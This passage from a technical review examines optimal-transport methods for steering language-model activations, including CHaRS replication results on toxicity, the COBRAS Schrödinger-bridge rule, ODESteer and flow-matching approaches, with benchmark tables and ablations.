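$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_j\Big(\sum_iP_{ij}\Big)b_j-\sum_i p_i a_i .$$

Every target cluster receives exactly its share of the mass, so the sum in brackets equals q_j. The cluster means, weighted by the clusters' shares, average to the mean of the whole cloud. Therefore

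$$\sum_i p_iD_i=\sum_j q_j b_j-\sum_i p_i a_i=m_\beta-m_\alpha=\delta .$$

The proof uses only the row and column sums of P, so it holds for the optimal plan, for an entropic plan with any amount of blurring, and even for a plan that pairs the clusters badly.

For example, suppose the source has three quarters of its mass in a cluster at 0 and one quarter in a cluster at 4, and the target has half its mass at 1 and half at 9. The means are 1 and 5, so δ = 4. The optimal plan preserves the order of the clusters. Two thirds of the cluster at 0 goes to 1 and one third goes to 9, for an average destination of 11/3, while all of the cluster at 4 goes to 9. A fully blurred plan spreads each cluster over the whole target, so both have an average destination of 5.

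| Plan | Displacement of the cluster at 0 | Displacement of the cluster at 4 | Average weighted by size | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp (optimal) | 11/3 | 5 | 4 | 13/3 |
| Fully blurred | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The routing weights determine how much of this difference between plans reaches an individual representation. Since they add up to 1,

$$\sum_i w_i(x)D_i-\delta=\sum_i\big(w_i(x)-p_i\big)D_i .$$

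If the weights equal the cluster sizes, x moves by δ under every plan. In the example, a point with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 moves by 4 under either plan. A point with all its weight on the cluster at 4 moves by 5 under the sharp plan and by 1 under the blurred one.

If σ is very large, the kernel treats all clusters alike, and the factor p_i makes the weights equal to the cluster sizes. Without p_i, the weights would all be the same, and every point would move by the unweighted average, 13/3 or 3, instead of the mean difference.

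### Why default CHaRS is close to a shift

A clustered map can therefore improve on the mean difference only if its weights differ from the cluster sizes. The bandwidth σ limits how much they can differ. Among the nearest half of the clusters, the largest kernel weight is at most e^(1/σ) times the smallest, a factor of about 2.7 at the default σ = 1 and about 22,000 at σ = 0.1.

In practice, the default weights are even more uniform. The released toxicity code fits four clusters to averages over whole texts but applies the map to individual tokens. Averaging removes most of the variation between tokens, so the four cluster means lie close together and far from any single token. In Makarov's measurements, the distance from a typical token to the source mean was 1.8 to 3.6 times the largest distance between any two cluster means.

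At such a distance, a token is almost equally far from every cluster, so the largest kernel weight for the typical token was only 11% to 29% above the smallest. The tokens' average displacement differed from δ by 0.7% to 2.7% of δ's length.

### The design of the comparison

Makarov tested whether these small differences affect the generated text. The experiments used two models without instruction tuning, Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. Makarov fitted every map to 2,000 toxic comments and 2,000 comments with no toxicity label from the Jigsaw collection. Most experiments steered only the output of the middle layer.

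The models continued 3,000 prompts with a toxicity score of at least 0.5, choosing the most probable token at each step for up to 50 tokens. The main measure of toxicity was the continuations' average score from the toxic-bert classifier. To measure fluency, Makarov used the continuations' median perplexity under Qwen2.5-1.5B and checked how often the text repeated itself.

Comparing maps only at equal strength would favour a map that changes activations more. Makarov therefore also ran the shift at strengths up to 6, found the strength at which it reached the same toxicity as the clustered map, and compared the two maps' perplexities at that level of toxicity.

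### Default CHaRS against the mean difference

At the middle layer, default CHaRS and the shift did not differ significantly in toxicity at any strength from 1 to 3. At strength 2, they produced identical continuations for 54% of the prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two methods are the same, so Makarov also ran equivalence tests. These compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, using the original CHaRS code to steer at every layer. The methods counted as equivalent if a 90% confidence interval for their relative difference lay within 10% for toxicity or 2% for perplexity. Makarov fixed these margins before the run but did not register them publicly.

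All eight tests, across two models, two strengths and two measures, showed equivalence. The intervals for toxicity lay between −5.6% and +6.3%, and those for perplexity between −0.9% and +0.9%. For comparison, the published advantage of CHaRS over Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B was 21%. Makarov found no advantage over Linear-AcT either, but did not test that pair for equivalence.

These results do not establish how CHaRS performs on the larger Llama and Qwen models, where its published advantage was greater. They also come from maps fitted to text averages. When Makarov kept the default settings but fitted the maps to last-token vectors, CHaRS left 34% less toxicity than the corresponding shift on Granite at strength 3, but there was no significant difference on Gemma.

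### More clusters and narrower routing

Makarov then built a map whose effect varies more from token to token. It uses 32 clusters, fitted to about 30,000 individual tokens per class, and a bandwidth of 0.1. Its transport plan is also much sharper, with a typical source cluster sending its mass to about two target clusters, compared with about 25 under the default regularisation.

The table compares each map with a mean-difference shift fitted to the same kind of vector. The last two columns compare the map's perplexity with the shift's, at the shift strength that gives the same toxicity. Negative numbers favour the clustered map. The nearly constant map is a control described below.

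| Map | Gemma, toxicity at strength 2 | Gemma, toxicity at strength 3 | Granite, toxicity at strength 2 | Granite, toxicity at strength 3 | Gemma, perplexity (map at strength 3) | Granite, perplexity (map at strength 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +5% | +2% | +1% | +1% | −1.4% | −0.3% |
| 32 clusters, narrow routing | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| 4 clusters, narrow routing | −16% | −31% | −1% | −18% | −2.9% | +1.9% |
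| Nearly constant map | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% | −2.0% | −7.5% |

At strength 3, the 32-cluster map left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the shift on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite, across three random starts of k-means. The advantage also appeared at other layers, but it almost disappeared at an early layer of Gemma at strength 3. At strength 1, the two methods did not differ significantly at the middle layer.

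The absolute gains are smaller than these percentages suggest, because the shift had already removed most of the toxicity. Of 3,000 continuations, the number with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 fell from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite.

At equal strength, the clustered map produced somewhat less fluent text than the shift, with 17% higher perplexity on Granite. But the shift needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to remove as much toxicity as the clustered map, and its text was then less fluent. With every map, steering at strength 3 raised perplexity by 23% to 37%, even on harmless prompts.

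### When a blurred plan breaks the text

The 32-cluster map needed the sharp plan. With the default regularisation and all other settings unchanged, it reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3. This did not happen with default CHaRS, whose nearly uniform weights hide the differences between the displacements.

The one-dimensional example suggests a reason. A fully blurred plan sends both clusters to 5 at strength 1. At strength 3, it moves the cluster at 0 by 15 and the cluster at 4 by only 3, so they land at 15 and 7, in reverse order and twice as far apart as before. At the same strength, the sharp plan sends them to 11 and 19, which preserves their order. Makarov suggested a similar explanation, that narrow routing passes each cluster's reversed offset on to its tokens, but did not test whether this caused the damage.

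The failure also shows that toxicity scores alone are not enough. On Granite at strength 2, the blurred version scored 36% lower for toxicity than the sharp one, but its text was already becoming repetitive.

### Disagreement between toxicity classifiers

Toxic-bert was trained on Jigsaw comments, and the maps were also fitted to Jigsaw comments. The maps may therefore have learned to remove the words that this classifier detects, without reducing other kinds of toxicity as much. To check this, Makarov scored the same continuations with two other classifiers, one trained on offensive tweets and one trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. The table shows the difference between the 32-cluster map and the shift at equal strength.

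| Classifier | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

The advantage on Granite was significant under all three classifiers. On Gemma, it was significant under the tweet classifier only at strength 3, and the differences under ToxiGen were not significant. The clusters with the longest displacements contained mostly profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters, so the map may work best on openly abusive language. No human raters evaluated the texts.

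### A nearly constant map also helps

The nearly constant map uses the same 32 clusters and the same sharp plan, but its bandwidth is 10 and its weights omit the factor p_i. Every token therefore moves by almost the same vector, close to the unweighted average of the displacements. This vector differs from δ by 15% to 18% of δ's length.

This map treats all tokens nearly alike, but at strength 3 it left about 30% less toxicity than the mean difference on both models, partly because it pushes 4% to 10% harder in the direction of δ. On Gemma, its perplexity was not significantly lower than the mean-difference shift's at the same toxicity, so a slightly stronger shift would have done about as well. On Granite, the map produced more fluent text at the same toxicity, which suggests that its direction was also somewhat better than δ.

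The 32-cluster map with narrow routing left clearly less toxicity than the nearly constant map on Granite, but not on Gemma. Even on Granite, the comparison doesn't prove that treating tokens differently helps, because the two maps differ in both bandwidth and weighting by cluster size.

Makarov also found that the narrow-routing map moves function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less along δ than the shift does, and words typical of toxic comments 1% to 6% more. The map also moves each token perpendicular to δ, by 0.3 to 0.4 times the length of δ, in a direction that varies by token. Any of these differences could explain the gain, and no experiment removed them one at a time.

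The results also do not show that optimal transport is necessary. Makarov did not test simpler ways of pairing the same clusters, such as sending each source cluster to its nearest target cluster. Other useful controls would be a random plan with the correct cluster sizes and a constant shift equal to the narrow-routing map's average displacement. If that shift worked as well as the map, the clusters would only have helped to find a better single vector.

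Makarov chose the settings partly from pilot runs on the same prompts used for the final evaluation, which may have made the 32-cluster map look somewhat better than it would on new prompts. The same pattern appeared on a second model, so reusing the prompts is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### Quantised models

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. This slightly changes the activations, so a map fitted to the original model might no longer suit the compressed one. Makarov tested an 8-bit format (INT8) and a 4-bit format (NF4).

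The averaging identity helps predict how quantisation affects a map. When the weights include the cluster sizes and σ is 1, the average displacement stays close to δ, so quantisation can change the average displacement only about as much as it changes δ. Refitting such maps on the 4-bit model changed their average displacement by 11% to 13%, almost the same as for the mean difference. Without the cluster sizes, the average displacement was much less stable, and a new random start of k-means alone changed it by 12% to 29%.

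The 32-cluster map kept its advantage after quantisation. At strength 3, it left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the shift on Gemma and 56% to 60% less on Granite. Reusing the original map on the 4-bit model, instead of refitting it, did not significantly increase toxicity. The confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than 14% of the toxicity that the shift leaves, so users can probably fit the map once and keep it after quantising the model.

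## Steering along a Schrödinger bridge

A transport plan can link individual examples instead of clusters. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) derives a steering rule, COBRAS, from such a plan. COBRAS did better than mean-difference steering in 11 of 12 tests, but the ablations suggest that the transport plan adds little and that most of the benefit comes from how COBRAS sets the steering strength.

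### Schrödinger's problem

In the early 1930s, Erwin Schrödinger considered a cloud of particles in Brownian motion, the random jitter of small grains in water. Suppose we observe the cloud at two times, and its final distribution is not the one that Brownian motion would normally produce. How did the particles most probably move in between? If Q is the distribution of Brownian paths, the answer is the distribution of paths P that solves

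$$\min_P\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_0=\alpha,\;P_1=\beta .$$

This P is the Schrödinger bridge from α to β. The divergence splits into one term for the endpoints and one for the paths between them. The second term is zero if particles travel between their endpoints as Brownian motion would, so only the pairing of endpoints remains to be chosen. In unit time, Brownian motion with variance ε goes from x to y with a density proportional to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2ε). Pairing the endpoints is therefore the entropic transport problem described earlier, with ε as the weight of the penalty. The paths are nearly straight when ε is small and wander more as it grows.

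Sinkhorn's algorithm finds two positive functions, φ and ψ, such that the plan is φ(x)ψ(y) times the Brownian density. Averaging them over Brownian motion gives functions φ_t and ψ_t for every time t between 0 and 1. Points that follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\nabla\log\frac{\psi_t(x)}{\varphi_t(x)}$$

then move from α exactly onto β, without any randomness.

### The steering rule

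Representations at the same layer have similar lengths. In the four models that Dalili and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of the lengths was 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. COBRAS therefore keeps each vector's length and changes only its direction, which is a point on a sphere. Distances on the sphere are angles. The method has four steps:

1. Use Sinkhorn's algorithm to fit an entropic plan between all undesired examples h⁻ and all desired examples h⁺.
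2. At a representation x, average the arrows towards the desired examples and subtract the average of the arrows towards the undesired ones:

$$v(x)=\sum_i w_i^+(x)\,\log_x(h_i^+)-\sum_j w_j^-(x)\,\log_x(h_j^-).$$

Here log_x(h) is the arrow from x towards h along the sphere, with a length equal to the angle between them.

3. Choose the total distance as T·s·g·θ, where T is the steering strength, g is the gate described below, and θ is the angle between x and the mean difference δ. The factor s = 1/(1 + e^(2κ cos θ)) reduces the strength for vectors that already point towards δ. At the default κ = 20, s is 0.98 when cos θ = −0.1, but only 0.02 when cos θ = 0.1.
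4. Cover this distance in ten equal steps, recomputing v each time.

The weights in step 2 combine the plan with a kernel K that falls with distance:

$$w_i^+(x)\;\propto\;K(x,h_i^+)\sum_j\varphi_j\,Q_{ji}\,K(x,h_j^-),$$

where Q_ji is the Brownian density between the two examples. In the experiments, however, the kernel's bandwidth was the squared distance from x to the farthest example, so K never fell below 0.61. The position of x can therefore change the relative weight of two examples by at most a factor of 2.7 from what the plan alone gives them. If all weights were equal and the space were flat, x would cancel out and v would be exactly δ.

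The gate g weakens steering on inputs unlike the fitting data. For each prompt, COBRAS computes a support score, which is high if both desired and undesired examples lie nearby, and ranks it against the scores of reference prompts from the fitting task. With a coverage setting of 0.7, the best-supported 70% of reference prompts get full-strength steering. Below that level of support, g falls steadily, reaching zero for a prompt with less support than every reference prompt.

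### The density-ratio limit

Dalili and colleagues prove that, as ε grows with the examples and bandwidth fixed, the plan stops mattering and v approaches

$$b\,\nabla\log\frac{\hat p_\beta(x)}{\hat p_\alpha(x)},$$

where b is the bandwidth and the two densities are kernel estimates from the desired and undesired examples. In this limit, COBRAS moves x in the direction in which the ratio of the densities rises fastest.

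Many earlier methods do the same under simpler models of the data. If desired and undesired examples are modeled as two Gaussians with identity covariance, the steering direction is the difference between their means. With a linear logistic classifier, the direction is the classifier's weight vector, as in Inference-Time Intervention. SphericalSteer rotates vectors towards δ, which corresponds to modeling desired examples with a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere and undesired examples with a uniform one.

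But increasing a density ratio is different from transport. In the earlier example of bell curves with means 0 and 3 and standard deviations 1 and 2, the gradient of the log ratio is 0.75(x + 1). A point at −2 moves left indefinitely, although the optimal map sends it to −1. A point at 3, the target mean, keeps moving right. Because neither point stops, the result depends heavily on the chosen strength. The exact bridge avoids this problem because φ_t and ψ_t change with time.

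### Which guarantees survive

COBRAS does not guarantee that the steered source matches the target. It replaces the time-dependent functions with fixed kernel sums, omits two terms of their gradient, and chooses the distance by a separate rule.

The convergence theorem guarantees little at the settings used in practice. It bounds the difference between v and its limit by 2π(e^(π²/2ε) − 1). Two such vectors can't differ by more than 4π, so the bound is informative only for ε above about 4.5. COBRAS sets ε to the squared median angle between an example and its fifth-nearest neighbour, so that angle would have to exceed 121 degrees for the bound to be informative. The theorem also assumes a fixed bandwidth, whereas COBRAS changes it at every step. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that their practical rule is optimal.

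Three guarantees still hold, and they follow from how COBRAS is constructed. It preserves the length of each vector, never moves a vector further than T times its angle to δ, and leaves a prompt unchanged if its support is below that of every reference prompt.

### ODESteer and the strength of the baseline

*ODESTEER* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the density ratio by fitting a logistic regression to 8,000 random quadratic features of the representation, then follows the gradient of the estimated log ratio, h, for ten steps. The direction of this gradient depends on the representation, unlike that of a linear classifier.

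The paper uses a result from control theory to argue that every path enters the region where h is positive and stays there. An exact path that enters this region does stay, because h never falls along it. But a path may never enter, because the method rescales each vector to length 1 before computing h. As a result, h can have several separate peaks, and a path may end at one where h is still negative.

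When Llama-3.1-8B was steered along a linear classifier's direction, 54.4% of its TruthfulQA answers were both truthful and informative. A single step along the quadratic classifier's gradient raised this to 62.1%, and ten steps, which follow a curved path, raised it to 63.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the quadratic features rather than the curved path.

ODESteer's advantage over mean-difference steering depends on tuning. Zhao and colleagues describe a search over strengths for only two of their baselines, neither of which is mean-difference steering, but Dalili and colleagues tried several strengths for it. The table gives the percentage of truthful and informative answers in both papers.

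| Model | Shift, Zhao | ODESteer, Zhao | Shift, Dalili | ODESteer, Dalili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 35.0 | 42.2 | 37.9 | 32.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 70.7 | 67.7 | 69.2 |

ODESteer's lead shrank from 14.0 to 2.0 points on Mistral and from 11.5 to 1.5 points on Llama. It disappeared on Falcon, but ODESteer's score also fell by 10 points there, so other settings may have differed.

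### Results on four models

Dalili and colleagues tested COBRAS without its gate on three tasks. The table shows helpfulness as the percentage of prompts on which a reward model preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one, truthfulness as the percentage of truthful and informative answers, and toxicity as the average Perspective API score of continuations of 500 toxic prompts.

| Task and model | No steering | Shift | Gaussian map | Linear-AcT | ODESteer | SphericalSteer | COBRAS |
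|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, Falcon | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 52.8 |
| Helpful, Mistral | 50.0 | 53.7 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Helpful, Llama | 50.0 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| Helpful, Qwen | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 51.9 |
| Truthful, Falcon | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 32.1 | 37.7 | 40.3 |
| Truthful, Mistral | 36.9 | 63.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 65.2 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
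| Truthful, Llama | 43.0 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Truthful, Qwen | 64.8 | 67.7 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 69.7 |
| Toxic, Falcon | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.188 | 0.147 | 0.138 |
| Toxic, Mistral | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Toxic, Llama | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.107 |
| Toxic, Qwen | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.114 |

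COBRAS had the best average in every row except Falcon's toxicity, where the shift removed more toxicity but made the text much less fluent, with a perplexity of 75.6 compared with 15.3 for COBRAS. On truthfulness, COBRAS beat the next-best method by 4.6 points on Llama but by at most 1.2 points on the other models, which is within the variation between runs. COBRAS also made answers less informative. On Llama, the share of informative answers fell from 97.6% to 84.9% with COBRAS and to 92.6% with the shift.

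The tuned shift beat the Gaussian map on truthfulness and toxicity for all four models. This comparison favours the shift, because the researchers ran the Gaussian map and Linear-AcT only at their published settings.

### What the gate adds

Steering for truthfulness can badly damage other abilities. Dalili and colleagues fitted four methods to TruthfulQA and tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on MMLU. They then added a simple gate to each method. The gate needs no transport plan and scales the edit down when the prompt is far from its 32nd-nearest undesired example.

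| Method | TruthfulQA, no gate | GSM8K, no gate | MMLU, no gate | TruthfulQA, gate | GSM8K, gate | MMLU, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 | – | – | – |
| Shift | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 60.4 | 58.2 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |

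Without a gate, COBRAS nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve maths problems, while the shift did less harm. With the gate, all four methods preserved that ability. With its own gate at a coverage of 0.8, COBRAS scored 64.8% on TruthfulQA and 48.6% on GSM8K, slightly better than with the simple gate.

The gate preserves these abilities by switching steering off. On Llama, at a coverage of 0.7, its average value was 85% on TruthfulQA, 7% on GSM8K and zero on MMLU. The gate may respond partly to a prompt's format rather than its topic, because the GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained worked examples. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries presented with the TruthfulQA instruction, the average was 50%.

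The simple gate also needs careful calibration. Raising its distance threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of the fitting data cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. On Mistral, the lower threshold blocked most of the steering on TruthfulQA itself.

### What the transport plan adds

To separate the parts of COBRAS, the researchers changed them one at a time on Llama, with a coverage of 0.7.

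| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBRAS | 63.6 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| Equal weights for all examples | 62.9 | 49.7 | 61.6 |
| Flat space instead of a sphere | 61.5 | 15.1 | 61.6 |
| Strength independent of alignment, same average step | 50.4 | 49.4 | 61.6 |
| No gate | 67.6 | 0.6 | 44.4 |

Weighting the examples equally removes the plan from the steering direction, and this lowered performance by only 0.7 points, less than the variation between runs. If the examples are at similar distances from x, the equal-weight direction is close to δ minus the part that would change the vector's length. The plan therefore hardly improved on the direction of a mean-difference shift. With so few examples in 4,096 dimensions, the fitted plan may also be far from the true one.

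Reducing the strength for well-aligned vectors mattered much more. SphericalSteer also does this but just rotates vectors towards δ, and with the same simple gate it came within 1.9 points of COBRAS. Adjusting the strength by alignment did not help on Qwen, where COBRAS scored 71.2% with constant s and 68.4% at the default setting. All these ablations concern truthfulness, so the plan might contribute more to helpfulness or detoxification.

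Summing over all pairs of examples also made each decoding step 32% slower. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps instead of ten cut the slowdown to 7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a neural network to carry a starting distribution onto a target distribution. Each training step draws a random point from each distribution, picks a place on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the velocity of travel along the line at that place. Where lines cross, the network learns their average velocity. If it learns this perfectly, following its velocities produces the target distribution, though usually not with the least movement.

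*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses flow matching to move representations of long-winded reasoning onto those of concise reasoning, because a shift aligns only the means. It also reports that flows in activation space can push representations towards infinity. TruthFlow, another method based on flow matching, had no consistent advantage over the shift in the ODESteer experiments, where its truthfulness scores ranged from 0.9 points lower to 3.6 points higher.

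Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, trained one flow per language model on about 270,000 examples, each paired with a description such as "Be helpful". To edit a representation, they run the flow part of the way backwards towards random noise under one description, then forwards under another. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer scored 90.8%, ODESteer 87.7%, no steering 85.9% and the shift 81.5%. On Llama-3.2-1B, ODESteer scored highest at 72.5%, followed by UniSteer at 68.0% and the shift at 65.3%. On ten *AxBench* concepts, UniSteer scored between 0.36 and 0.74 out of 2 across three models, and the shift between 0.04 and 0.14.

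*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAS, which also moves representations with a learned velocity but has no target distribution to match. Training adjusts the velocity directly so that the language model writes the desired text. On *AxBench* concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.015 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With Gemma-2-9B, its lead over prompting was small (1.113 versus 1.091). On the smaller model, moving the representations in three steps rather than one raised the score from 0.837 to 1.015.

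Jin and colleagues also compared Activation Transport with the mean difference at the same layer, on concepts for which both methods had training examples. Activation Transport scored 0.144 on the smaller model and 0.270 on the larger one, compared with 0.178 and 0.322 for the mean difference.
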